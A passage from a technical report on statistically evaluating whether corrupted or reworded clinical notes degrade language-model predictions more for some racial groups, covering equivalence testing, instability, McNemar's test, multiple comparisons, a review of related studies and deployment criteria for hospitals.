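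Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof the other way round. The evaluator first chooses the largest difference that would be acceptable, say 0.02, and claims equivalence only if the data rule out anything larger. In practice, the 90% interval for the difference in effects must lie entirely between −0.02 and +0.02. (The interval is 90% because the method consists of two one-sided tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate.)

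Again assuming a standard deviation of 0.15, these would be the results for Gemini with OCR errors:

| Group compared with White | Difference in effects | 90% interval | Equivalent within 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.0035 | −0.011 to +0.004 | Yes |
| Other | −0.0104 | −0.026 to +0.005 | No |

An ordinary test would find no significant difference for either group. The equivalence test provides reasonable evidence that the difference is small for Black patients, but hardly any evidence at all for Other patients.

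Clinicians and patients should help choose the limit before anyone sees the results. A limit of 0.02 may be acceptable for average recall over 46 categories but not for missed sepsis. A stricter limit requires more patients. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.01 would require about 2,900 patients in the smaller group, alongside Koo's White sample. A hospital concerned only about extra harm to the minority group can use a one-sided version of the test, which checks that the lower end of the interval is above −0.02.

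### Answers that change between identical runs

Some predictions differ between the clean and corrupted notes only because the model's answers vary from run to run. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often answers vary this way. They wrote 16 fictional patient cases and had a model make six yes-or-no decisions about each, such as whether to admit the patient or prescribe an opioid. They ran every case ten times without changing anything and compared each run with every other.

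The main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different decisions in 8.7% of these comparisons (374 of 4,320). The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the instructions gave no criteria. Of the 96 combinations of case and decision, 75 came out the same all ten times. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Four of the six were small models that ran on a laptop, so these figures are a poor guide to the rate for the models a hospital would buy today.

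Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. It removed all disagreement between answers in three of the four models run on a laptop and most of it in the fourth. But the answers from a model accessed over the internet still differed in 22 of 960 comparisons. This is probably because a commercial service processes many users' requests together, and the mix of requests slightly changes the rounding in its calculations. Koo used temperature 0 with two such services and reports no repeat runs on the clean notes, so some of the small changes in the tables may not come from corruption.

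A pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues illustrates the danger. Changing the patient in four cases from a privately insured White man to a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions, which looks like bias. Resubmitting the original description without any change altered 5 of 24. (An accidental rewording of one instruction affected both counts, so neither is a reliable rate.)

The obvious remedy is to count how many predictions flip between clean and corrupted notes and subtract the number that flip between identical runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this is a weak measure, and their algebra applies to corruption as well as to changes in a patient's description. Let p be the probability that the model flags a patient on the clean notes and q the probability on the corrupted notes. With one run on each version, the answers differ if the model flags the patient on one version only:

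expected flips = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Two runs on the clean notes disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs on the corrupted notes with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these is

average instability = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves p² + q² − 2pq, which is (q − p)². Therefore

expected flips = average instability + (effect of corruption)²

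Suppose corruption lowers the chance of flagging an ill patient from 0.80 to 0.70. The average instability is 0.37 and the expected flip rate is 0.38. The model misses ten more of every hundred ill patients, but the flip rate exceeds the average instability by only one per hundred, because the formula squares the effect (0.10² = 0.01).

Rerunning the model on only the clean notes can be even more misleading. If corruption lowers the chance of flagging a patient from 0.20 to 0.10, a clean run and a corrupted run are expected to differ 26% of the time, but two clean runs would differ 32% of the time. Corruption then seems to make the model more consistent, even though the model flags half as many of these patients.

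Flip rates are also a bad way to compare racial groups. If the model flags ill patients with probability 0.95 in group A and 0.60 in group B, and corruption has no effect on either, about 10% of predictions will still flip in group A and 48% in group B. The rates differ because the model is less certain about group B, which may be a problem in itself but isn't caused by corruption.

The difference in effects avoids these problems because it keeps the direction of each change, so random flips cancel out on average. Instability still adds noise, which the evaluator can reduce by running the model several times on each version of the notes and averaging the results. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Each additional run helps less, because extra runs can't reduce the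 variation between patients.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose a model flags a patient 52% of the time at its usual temperature. At temperature 0, it would always flag that patient, but if corruption lowered the probability to 48%, it would never do so. A four-point shift would appear as a complete reversal, and the results would no longer describe the model at its usual temperature. The evaluation should use the same temperature as the hospital will.

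### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is the standard way to check whether corruption changes a yes-or-no result within one group. It ignores patients whose result stayed the same and compares the number whose result got worse with the number whose result got better:

z = (worse − better) / √(worse + better)

If corruption has no effect, a changed result is equally likely to get worse or better. In the heart failure example, results got worse for 15 ill patients in group B and better for 3, so z is (15 − 3)/√(15 + 3), or 2.83, and the p-value is 0.005. In group A, results got worse for 20 and better for 8, so z is 2.27 and the p-value is 0.02.

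When few results change, the version of the test matters. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, illustrate this with a study of 21 children who had stem cell transplants. After the transplant, seven children had developed overreactive airways and one had recovered from them. The formula above gives a p-value of 0.034, while an exact calculation from coin-toss probabilities gives 0.070. The exact test, which textbooks often recommend for small samples, is too cautious. When there was no real effect, it produced false positives only about 2% of the time on average, well under the permitted 5%, so it misses more real effects. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed result from the exact p-value. It gives 0.039 for the transplant study, and its false-positive rate did not exceed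 5% in any of the 9,595 scenarios they examined. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, also notes that researchers often prefer the mid-p version for small and moderate samples.

The test works with a single run per patient, even if the model is unstable, because random flips are equally likely in both directions. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked this by simulation. When a change in the patient's description raised the chance of a decision by 0.10 in every case, the exact test detected it 15% of the time with 50 cases, 44% with 100 and 94% with 300. But when the change raised the chance in half the cases and lowered it in the rest, the test detected an effect only 5% of the time with 300 cases. Corruption could have such mixed effects, since a misread potassium value might hide illness in one patient and suggest it in another. Evaluators should therefore report changes in both directions.

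Running McNemar's test separately in each group doesn't show whether corruption harms one group more than the other. In the heart failure example, both groups have significant losses, but a direct test of the difference in effects gives a p-value of about 0.07. *Test statistic and sample size for a two-sample McNemar test* (Feuer and Kessler, 1989) extends McNemar's test to compare the changes in two groups. Xiang later showed that this extension usually produces too many false positives and suggested a corrected version. The paired bootstrap can also test whether the effects differ, and it works for scores that aren't yes or no, so there is little reason to use the extension here.

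### Many groups, corruptions and diagnoses

Comparing five smaller groups with White patients, under four corruptions, for 46 diagnoses and two error rates, takes 1,840 tests. If corruption affected every group equally, about 92 of these tests would still be significant at the 5% level, so an evaluator who searched for the worst diagnosis in the worst-affected group would almost certainly find an alarming difference.

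The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 1,840 tests, a p-value would have to be below 0.00003, which small groups could hardly ever reach. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results the evaluator reports, instead of trying to prevent even one. The evaluator ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than

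0.05 × rank / number of tests

and reports that result and all those ranked above it. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared how six models ranked the decisions by instability, which took 15 tests. The smallest p-value was 0.017, which would normally count as significant, but the limit for the first of 15 is 0.0033 and no other result passed either, so they made no claim from it.

Planning fewer tests is better. An evaluator could choose three serious diagnoses and corrupt the notes with the mixture of errors found in the hospital's own records. With five groups and one error rate, that makes 15 tests. Even then, a Bonferroni correction would require about 80% more patients to detect the same difference than a single test would. Other comparisons can go in an appendix as ideas to test on new patients.

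Another option is to begin with one test of whether the corruption effect varies among the groups at all. Godolphin and colleagues describe a statistic for combining trials that works here too. If individual changes have the same standard deviation (SD) in every group, it is

Q = sum over groups of [patients × (group's effect − overall effect)²] / SD²

With six groups and equal true effects, Q should be about 5 on average. For Koo's results with OCR errors, it comes out like this:

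| Assumed SD | Gemini: Q (p-value) | GPT-4o-mini: Q (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.0 (0.85) | 3.8 (0.58) |
| 0.10 | 4.5 (0.48) | 8.6 (0.13) |

Under either assumption, chance can account for the differences between groups.

According to *Closed testing using surrogate hypotheses with restricted alternatives*, the usual advice in medical research is to analyse subgroups separately only if an overall test of this kind is significant. That is too strict for a fairness evaluation, because White patients make up 72% of Koo's sample and harm confined to 240 Asian patients could easily fail to raise Q enough to reach significance. If the evaluator planned a comparison in advance for a group the hospital has reason to worry about, they should run it whatever the overall test finds.

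## What experiments on altered medical text have found about groups

Koo's experiment seems to be the only one, even counting studies from 2026, that reports a language model's clinical predictions separately by racial group after OCR errors, homophone swaps or copying. Other researchers have altered medical text by adding typos, changing how a patient talks or rewriting whole notes, and some compared groups of patients. Their results indicate which kinds of change are likely to matter, but none of them reports how the effects differ between racial groups.

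### Typos, tone and gender in patients' messages

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered each of about 200 medical questions in nine ways. People had posted some of the questions on Reddit, and the others were about fictional cancer patients. To imitate typos, a program inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions. It also added stray spaces and line breaks, or changed the whole text to lower case or capitals. A language model rewrote the questions in uncertain language ("maybe", "I think") or colourful language ("wow", "really"), and swapped or removed the patient's gender. Four models, including GPT-4, then answered the questions, and the smallest, Llama-3-8B, also extracted the advice from every answer.

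The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so their advice sometimes changed even when the message didn't. The researchers therefore reran the unaltered messages and subtracted the changes this produced. The table gives the remaining increases, in percentage points, for advice on whether patients should manage the problem at home.

| Change to the message | Advice changed in either direction | Switched to managing at home | Switched to managing at home, wrongly |
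|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra white space | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The first column of results shows how much more often the advice changed, which the paper summarises as an average of about 7 to 9%. Switches to managing at home, a separate measure, rose by about 5 points on average over all nine changes to the text, and wrong switches rose by about 4.

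Even the 5 points may overstate the harm, because they leave out switches away from managing at home. Suppose a model recommends managing at home 10% of the time for half the patients and 90% of the time for the other half, and typos change these figures to 20% and 80%. Overall, it still recommends managing at home half the time. But switches to that advice occur in 13% of cases between the original and altered messages, compared with 9% between two runs of the original, so the measure rises by four points.

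*Sense and Sensitivity*, a follow-up by Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), makes this possibility more plausible. It compared five models with ten physicians and found that most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. Changes of gender or tone often made this worse. Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points, from 91.7%. In cases where most physicians gave the same advice before and after a change, the models lost between 1.3 and 14.2 points on average, while the physicians gained 0.8. Models therefore react to tone when physicians don't, but the two studies differ on whether patients get too little care or too much. The follow-up didn't test typos or white space.

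The 2025 study also tested diagnosis on about 1,300 exam-style cases, each presented in four formats: the written case, a short and a longer simulated consultation, and a summary of the longer one. Depending on the format, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 7.5 points when typos were added, 7.4 to 7.7 when the patient's gender was swapped, and 5.2 to 7.6 when exclamation marks replaced full stops. It is hard to see why exclamation marks should make a model misdiagnose so many patients. Since such different changes caused such similar losses, something common to all the altered runs may be responsible, which would weaken the typo result as evidence that random noise does harm. Putting the unaltered cases through the same steps a second time would test for such a common cause.

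Gourabathina and colleagues found that the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients after white space was added. Most of the alterations also led the models to withdraw advice to see a clinician more often from women than from men. However, the men and women in the data had asked about different problems, so gender may not be the cause. Only the gender swap changes the patient's gender while keeping the rest of the case the same. In the diagnosis test, gaps between men and women that were present in the original cases tended to persist after an alteration. Because corruption left these gaps in place, as it did the one at hospital X, they don't show that it harms women more.

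### The same illness in another voice

In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) changed how patients tell their story while trying to keep the medical facts the same. A Gemini model retold 1,000 exam cases in three voices: a clinical one resembling a doctor's summary, a socioeconomic one focused on money and work, and a cultural one with references to family and tradition and bodily metaphors. Twelve open models, all small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, answered the exam questions.

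In one case, the original text states that a patient with dementia has "no hallucinations", and in the cultural version the patient denies seeing phantoms or spirits. Eight of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease when given the clinical retelling, but with the cultural version 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which is known for causing visual hallucinations. They seem to have treated the mention of spirits as a symptom, although the patient denied seeing any.

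Average accuracy was 63.5% with the clinical voice, 54.6% with the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% with the cultural voice. The pooled loss for the two patient voices was 9.6 percentage points (95% interval 8.2 to 11.0), and every model was less accurate with each of them than with the clinical voice. Larger models were more accurate overall, but their losses weren't noticeably smaller. The largest model had only 24 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about today's best models.

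The voices differed in other ways too. The patient versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, often added relevant details such as a home remedy, and stated the patient's age as a number only about half the time. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases without some of these differences:

| Cases compared | Number | Loss of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
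| All cases | 1,000 | 9.6 |
| At most one relevant detail added to each patient version | 344 | 9.4 |
| Age given as a number in both patient versions | 299 | 8.5 |
| Both conditions met | 106 | 6.5 |
| Socioeconomic version that also contains the whole original text | 84 | 6.8 |

The last row is the most informative because it shows that the added story lowers a model's accuracy even when the model has all the original facts. The cases are few, though, and they aren't a random sample.

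The remaining difference is that the Gemini model wrote the clinical versions in the third person at a temperature of 0.25, and the patient versions in the first person at 0.90. A plain first-person retelling at 0.90 would show how much of the loss comes from voice. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run this comparison, and they don't claim that voice is the only cause.

### Rewriting the account first

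The most effective remedy that Singh and colleagues tried was to have the same model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical summary and then answer from the summary alone. They tested it on the 11 models that could follow the instructions:

| Method | Accuracy, clinical voice | Accuracy, patient voices | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Instruction to ignore the patient's voice | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
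| That instruction plus step-by-step reasoning | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Facts extracted into a fixed form | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Account rewritten as prose | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

Extracting the facts into a form narrows the gap between groups as much as rewriting does, but it makes the answers worse for everybody. Reporting only the gap would hide this decline. Rewriting mostly closes the gap by improving the answers for patients who were worse off.

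But rewriting also introduces errors. The model added a vital sign, laboratory value or dose that wasn't in the original to 29% of the rewritten socioeconomic accounts, 19% of the cultural ones and 8% of the clinical ones. If people from one racial group more often describe their illness in ways that lead a model to invent details, rewriting would expose that group to more corruption even while raising the model's average accuracy for them.

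### Wording that casts doubt on the patient

Doctors sometimes write notes that imply a patient is exaggerating or difficult. Such notes show how much wording can influence a model, although they aren't corrupted, because the doctor chose the words. For *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote a neutral note for each of four conditions (sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia), then replaced up to 21 phrases with ones that doubted, blamed or belittled the patient. In one note, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'"

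Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose among four treatment plans, which scored 0, 50 or 100 depending on how much care they offered. All nine tended to choose plans offering less care when the notes contained stigmatizing language. A single altered phrase shifted the decisions significantly, and more phrases shifted them further. Expressions of doubt had the largest effect.

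Some of the substitutions changed facts as well as tone. In the neutral note on sickle cell disease, the man "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed", while in the other he "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". A careful doctor might prescribe differently after reading the second version. The scoring also counts more care as better, which isn't always true of opioids. These problems make the size of the effect uncertain, but they don't easily explain why it appeared in all four conditions.

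Each note came in 128 versions with different patient names, ages, genders and races, except that all the sickle cell patients were Black. Race and the other labels had far less influence on the models than the wording did. Huang and colleagues don't report whether stigmatizing wording reduced care more for patients labelled Black than for those labelled White, and the sickle cell notes can't provide that comparison.

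The wording could cause a racial disparity even if it has the same effect on every group, because real notes about Black patients contain more of it. In the comparison of 13 million notes from a Mid-Atlantic US health system, notes about Black patients were 50% more likely to contain language that undermined the patient's competence and 16% more likely to contain language that undermined their sincerity, according to Medical Economics' *Clinicians more often question credibility of Black patients in medical notes*. Penn LDI describes a study of more than 260,000 home health notes. About 10% of the notes contained judgmental language, and Black and Hispanic patients were 14% more likely than White patients to have it in their notes.

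The average difference per note may be small. If 10% of White patients' notes and 11.4% of Black patients' notes contain such language, and it lowers the care score by 20 points, the average score would be only about 0.3 points lower for Black patients. The harm would fall almost entirely on the patients whose notes contain the language. Doctors could spread it further by pasting old notes, along with the judgments in them, into new ones.

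In the experiment with stigmatizing notes, Huang and colleagues' results on rewriting conflict with those of Singh and colleagues. Having models rewrite the notes in neutral language before deciding helped less than having them reason step by step. The difference may come from the tasks. A model can summarize a patient's story by leaving out everything that isn't medical, but in a doctor's note the judgment is part of the medical sentence, so the model has to identify it before removing it. Huang and colleagues also tested rewriting only on the most biased model for each condition, so their result may not apply to other models.

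### Notes that a language model has rephrased

In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes*, Liu and colleagues had three small language models rephrase 4.6 million notes from the MIMIC databases. They then trained ordinary classifiers to predict in-hospital death and 30-day readmission from either the original or the rephrased notes. Rephrasing didn't significantly change how fair the predictions were.

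This is weak evidence that race makes no difference. The published fairness score is an average over three comparisons: older and younger patients, women and men, and White and non-White patients. A change that affects one racial group is diluted at each stage. Suppose rephrasing lowered the TPR by 0.20 for a single group and affected nobody else. With the racial mix of Koo's sample, and with everyone not recorded as White counted as non-White, the result would be:

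| Stage of averaging | If only Black patients are harmed | If only Asian patients are harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the group's own TPR | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Change in the TPR of all non-White patients | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| After averaging with the unchanged FPR gap | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| After averaging with the age and gender comparisons | 0.017 | 0.004 |

The table assumes no initial gaps between White and non-White patients. The model would miss 20 more of every hundred ill Asian patients, yet the published score would change by less than half a point out of a hundred. If rephrasing harmed one minority group and helped another, the score might not change at all.

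The test sets were small, too. Each had about 3,350 patients, and about 13% of those in the readmission test were readmitted within 30 days. If 3% of them were Asian, as in Koo's sample, the test would include about 13 readmitted Asian patients.

The choice of tasks also made harm less likely to appear. Rephrasing lost many details, and one model kept only about 31% of the facts in long notes. This hardly affected predictions of death or readmission, which depend on how ill a patient is overall, but it made assigning exact diagnosis codes less accurate. Liu and colleagues measured fairness only for the death and readmission predictions. They also trained each classifier on the kind of notes it would later read, so it could adapt to the rephrased style. A hospital's language model usually would not be retrained for a new scribe or scanner.

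### Noise compared with meaning

Changes in meaning or voice have had clearer effects than random character errors. The cleanest comparison comes from the 2025 study of patient messages, which tested both on the same messages and models. Colourful language changed the advice on managing at home almost twice as often as typos did, and led to more than three times as many wrong switches. Voice and stigmatizing wording also had effects in every model tested. By contrast, Joshi found no large drops from typing errors, and Koo's average scores barely changed.

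Changing a message to lower case doesn't alter its meaning, but it caused more wrong switches than uncertain language did (4.6 points against 2.3). Koo's experiment converted all the notes to lower case. If current models react to lower case in the same way, Koo's "clean" notes already contained a change that affects predictions. Comparing them with the corrupted versions would not reveal this effect, because both were in lower case.

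The studies also differ in how much text they gave the models. A typical Reddit message was 175 words long and an exam case was even shorter, while a discharge summary is far longer. Corruption can also change the meaning of the text, as when dictation software adds a "no".

### Why gender and voice can't stand in for race

The finding that a model treats women differently after a change in the text shows that such changes can affect groups unequally, but not that the same will happen for Black or Asian patients. Gender affects which illnesses a model expects, how people write and what doctors write about them, and race may affect each of these differently or not at all. The gender result is a good reason to run the test for race, but it isn't enough to predict the size of the effect or which group would do worse.

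Voice is a poor substitute for race because people of every race speak in many ways. In the study by Singh and colleagues, a single language model generated the cultural and socioeconomic accounts. Three physicians checked the facts, but nobody from any community checked whether the accounts sounded authentic. Singh and colleagues say the voices aren't portraits of real communities.

Even dialect, which is more closely linked to race, is an unreliable way to test for racial bias. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) used several cues to suggest a person's race to a model. One cue was translating health questions into African American Vernacular English, so that "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss". The paper's conclusions about bias depended on the cue, so a study that used only dialect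 could get a different result from one that stated the patient's race.

Experiments that state the patient's race directly are also hard to interpret. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added openings such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to 150 exam questions, and 20.3% of six models' answers changed. But they compared each answer with one given without any opening, so some of the change may come from adding a sentence at all, especially where it doesn't fit, as in a question about the statistics of a research study. Some may also come from run-to-run instability, which *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) says researchers must measure before they call a difference bias. Even a real reaction to the racial label wouldn't show what corruption does, because the text was undamaged.

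Research on speech comes closer to the right design. *Beyond WER* (2026) runs clean and noisy recordings of the same consultation through speech recognition and keeps the language model's settings fixed, to trace mistakes in the final note back to the noise. *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* tests an AI scribe with different accents and speech impairments. A study that combined the two, with real speakers from several racial groups and a clinical decision as the outcome, would measure how often the software transcribes each group's speech incorrectly and how much those errors affect the decision.

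A smaller test could use existing data. Huang and colleagues have published their models' raw answers, including those for Asian, Black, Hispanic and White versions of the same obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia notes. Subtracting the score for neutral wording from the score for stigmatizing wording within each racial label, then comparing the results, would show how the effect of the wording differs by race, although only for fictional patients and for wording that a doctor chose.

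## Deciding whether to deploy, and under what conditions

A hospital that has measured both exposure and susceptibility can combine them into a number of patients:

extra missed cases = patients with the condition × share of their notes with corruption × drop in TPR on corrupted notes

In this invented example, two groups each have 10,000 patients with a condition. Corruption affects 20% of group A's notes and 40% of group B's.

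| Drop in TPR on corrupted notes | Extra missed cases, group A | Extra missed cases, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points in both groups | 10,000 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 100 | 10,000 × 0.40 × 0.05 = 200 |
| 5 points in group A, 8 in group B | 100 | 10,000 × 0.40 × 0.08 = 320 |

In the first row, the groups are equally susceptible to corruption, but it causes twice as many missed cases in group B, so unequal exposure alone can produce inequity.

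The hospital can also use the formula to choose a remedy. In the second row, reducing group B's exposure to 20% would cut its extra missed cases from 320 to 160, while improving the model until group B lost only 5 points would cut them to 200. In this case the hospital should look at its scanners and dictation software first, though with other numbers improving the model could prevent more missed cases.

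The hospital has to measure the share of corrupted notes among patients who have the condition. If the sickest patients arrive with the most faxed pages, the hospital-wide share will be too low. The corruption in the experiment must also be about as severe as the hospital's own errors.

The same calculation works for false alarms, using patients without the condition and the rise in FPR. These patients usually far outnumber those with the condition, so even a small rise can produce many false alarms. If group B also had 90,000 patients without the condition, a rise of one percentage point in FPR on 40% of their notes would mean 360 more false alarms.

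Rates per 10,000 make groups comparable, but a hospital should also report the actual counts. If group B has only 500 patients with the condition, 320 per 10,000 is 16 people.

### A rule fixed in advance

Before anyone sees the results, the hospital should write down the largest difference in missed cases between groups that it would accept, and why. Suppose a model screens for early signs of sepsis on a ward where nurses check every patient several times a day. Clinicians might accept 100 extra missed cases per 10,000 in one group because the nurses would soon catch most of them. If a negative result ended the investigation, they might accept only 20.

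When corruption is equally common in both groups, this limit also sets the largest acceptable difference in effects:

largest acceptable difference in effects = acceptable excess / share of notes with corruption

An allowed excess of 100 per 10,000 is 0.01. The difference in effects can then be at most 0.05 if 20% of notes are corrupted, and at most 0.025 if 40% are. Unequal exposure uses up part of the allowed excess. In the first row of the table above, it uses up the whole amount, so the model passes only if errors in group B's notes affect it no more than errors in group A's.

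The result can be clearly within the limit, clearly over it, or inconclusive. In the heart failure example, the difference in effects was −0.08, with a 90% interval from about −0.15 to −0.01. If corruption affects 30% of the notes in both groups, the excess in group B is 240 missed cases per 10,000, with an interval from about 20 to 460. A limit of 100 lies inside that interval, so the tool could meet the limit or far exceed it. With four times as many patients and the same rates, the interval would be about 130 to 350, and the hospital would know that the tool exceeds the limit.

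The rule has to state what happens in the undecided case, because otherwise whoever wants the tool will treat "no significant difference" as a pass. There are several options, each with a catch:

| Response | What it offers | The catch |
|---|---|---|
| Gather more data | A narrower interval | Halving the width takes four times as many patients |
| Pool hospitals | More patients from small groups, if all the hospitals run the same model and prompt | Each hospital must still count its own errors, since scanners and scribes differ |
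| Restrict use to undamaged notes | Fewer errors caused by corruption | With exposure of 20% and 40%, twice as many patients in group B lose access to the tool |
| Require human review | A person can correct the model | Reviewing the model's flags finds false alarms, but nothing prompts anyone to review a missed case |

Human review protects against missed illness only if someone also reads the notes of patients the model did not flag. That is much more work, so hospitals may be tempted to skip it.

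### Waiting, and what waiting costs

The best argument for withholding a tool until a hospital has tested it adequately on small groups is that monitoring after deployment could take years to detect the harm. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a TPR has fallen from 0.80 to 0.70, a hospital needs about 110 cases. If it sees 240 patients from a group each year and 5% have the disease, it would have 12 cases a year and need about nine years. During that time the group would bear a risk that the hospital had already ruled out for White patients. Withdrawing a tool is also harder than withholding it, because staff will have arranged their work around it. The supplier also has less reason to pay for more tests once it has made the sale.

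But delay can also harm the small groups. Suppose doctors working alone find 70% of cases in both groups, and doctors with the tool find 80% in group A and 76% in group B. The tool creates a four-point gap, but withholding it from everyone would leave more cases undiagnosed in both groups, 1,000 of every 10,000 in group A and 600 of every 10,000 in group B. Withholding it from group B alone would widen the gap to ten points and would probably be illegal in the United States. The research on painkillers for Black patients also suggests that doctors' own decisions can be biased. If hospitals had to test about 2,550 patients from every group, the number needed to detect a difference of 0.01 in Koo's recall, many could never deploy any tool.

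What the tool replaces should decide the matter. If it gives a second look to patients who would get the usual care anyway, a small group has little to lose from a launch and may well gain. If a negative answer cancels a scan or a follow-up call, nobody is left to catch the error, and the hospital should wait. The rule therefore needs a second condition, that no group does worse with the tool than without it. (A second look can turn into a replacement if doctors start to rely on it, so the hospital has to check this again after launch.)

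A hospital can also run the model on real notes for some months without showing its answers to anyone treating the patients. This collects cases with the errors that occur in the hospital's own notes and puts no patient at risk. It can't show how doctors would react to the answers, but it is much better than deploying the model without this evidence or delaying indefinitely.

### Comparing the remedies

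Repairing text at the source has the best evidence. Professional transcriptionists removed nearly all the errors from the dictated drafts that Zhou and colleagues checked. The corrections help every later reader, human or machine. However, transcription adds cost and delay, and it can't supply results for tests that were never ordered.

Automatic correction is cheaper but much less reliable. The program for Uzbek scans corrected nearly all simulated errors but few real ones, so a supplier's demonstration may not show how well a corrector will work on real notes. A corrector will also miss a potassium value misread as 3.9, because 3.9 is plausible, and it may replace a rare drug name with a common one. Similarly, having a language model rewrite patients' accounts raised accuracy but also added invented details. A hospital that wants automatic correction should also run it on clean notes, count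 the errors it introduces for each group, and keep the original text.

A program could also flag badly damaged notes for a person to check. It could catch "h1story", a blank after "Potassium" or two different values for "today", but not a plausible wrong number. There seems to be no direct evidence on how well this works for clinical notes, but Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorization, in which an insurer approves treatment beforehand, suggests that reviewers don't simply accept a machine's decisions. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and approvals rose to 84% after clinical review, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Reviewers thus reversed about 58% of the cases that the AI had not approved. These were decisions about payment, though, and the figures don't establish that the reviewers were right. If group B's notes are corrupted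 twice as often, flagging will also make its patients wait for a human check about twice as often.

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy to try. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025) collected about 400 intensive care cases from MIMIC-IV that a model had got wrong. For each new patient, a program added the most similar of these cases to the prompt, along with its correct outcome. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, rose from 0.806 to 0.873. Disparities fell by more than 90% between the sexes and in "certain White–Black comparisons", which implies that other comparisons improved less.

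It is unclear whether this would help with corruption. The model received vital signs, laboratory results and other structured data instead of notes, and the search for a similar case depends on values that corruption may damage. If a potassium of 5.9 were misread as 3.9, the search could return the wrong case. Cases of the same race are also given preference, so patients from small groups have fewer cases to match. If Asian patients made up 3% of the collection, as they do in Koo's sample, it would include only 12 of them. Overall, the program found no close enough match for about 30% of patients.

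### Koo's proposed remedy

Koo proposes a method that combines step-by-step prompting with merged diagnosis labels, and reports that the full version beats every reduced version on both accuracy and subgroup fairness. The test used GPT-4o-mini on clean notes and notes with OCR errors. These are the results for recall@10:

| Version of the method | Clean notes, all patients | Effect of OCR errors, all patients | Effect of OCR errors, race unknown |
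|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.3629 | −0.0006 | +0.0036 |
| Without step-by-step prompting | 0.3580 | −0.0009 | +0.0009 |
| Without demographic information | 0.3425 | +0.0048 | −0.0005 |
| Without label grouping | 0.1085 | −0.0128 | −0.0074 |

Step-by-step prompting adds 0.0049 to recall on clean notes. For patients with nine diagnoses each, that is roughly one more correct diagnosis for every 23 patients. With 8,000 patients, the gain is probably real, since the margin of error would be about 0.003 if individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.15. But the gain in accuracy is small, and the prompting hardly improves robustness, because OCR errors change overall recall by less than 0.001 with or without it. Nearly all of the method's apparent benefit comes from label grouping, which makes the question easier.

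The evidence on fairness is even weaker. Koo's "fairness" figures are rates for single groups, so they would rise even if a method helped every group equally, and the figures given for patients of unknown race may actually be for White patients. In the version with 17 broad headings, the figure for patients aged 18 to 40 rises 23%, from 0.0528 on clean notes to 0.0650 on notes with OCR errors, while their recall barely changes. Taken at face value, this would mean that OCR errors made the model fairer.

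The recall figures allow a rough check of whether step-by-step prompting helps. With the prompting, recall for patients of unknown race is 0.0008 above the overall average on clean notes and 0.0050 above it on notes with OCR errors. Without it, the differences are 0.0017 and 0.0035. The prompting narrowed the gap on clean notes and widened it on notes with OCR errors, but both changes were below 0.002, and the margin of error for a group of 221 people would be around 0.02. Koo's results give a hospital no reason to expect that this method will protect minority patients from corrupted notes, though they don't rule it out. A fair test would run each version on all six groups and compare how much the effects differ.

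### Legal duties in December 2026

The main rules in the United States and the European Union do not explicitly require anyone to test a medical model on corrupted notes or to report the results by race.

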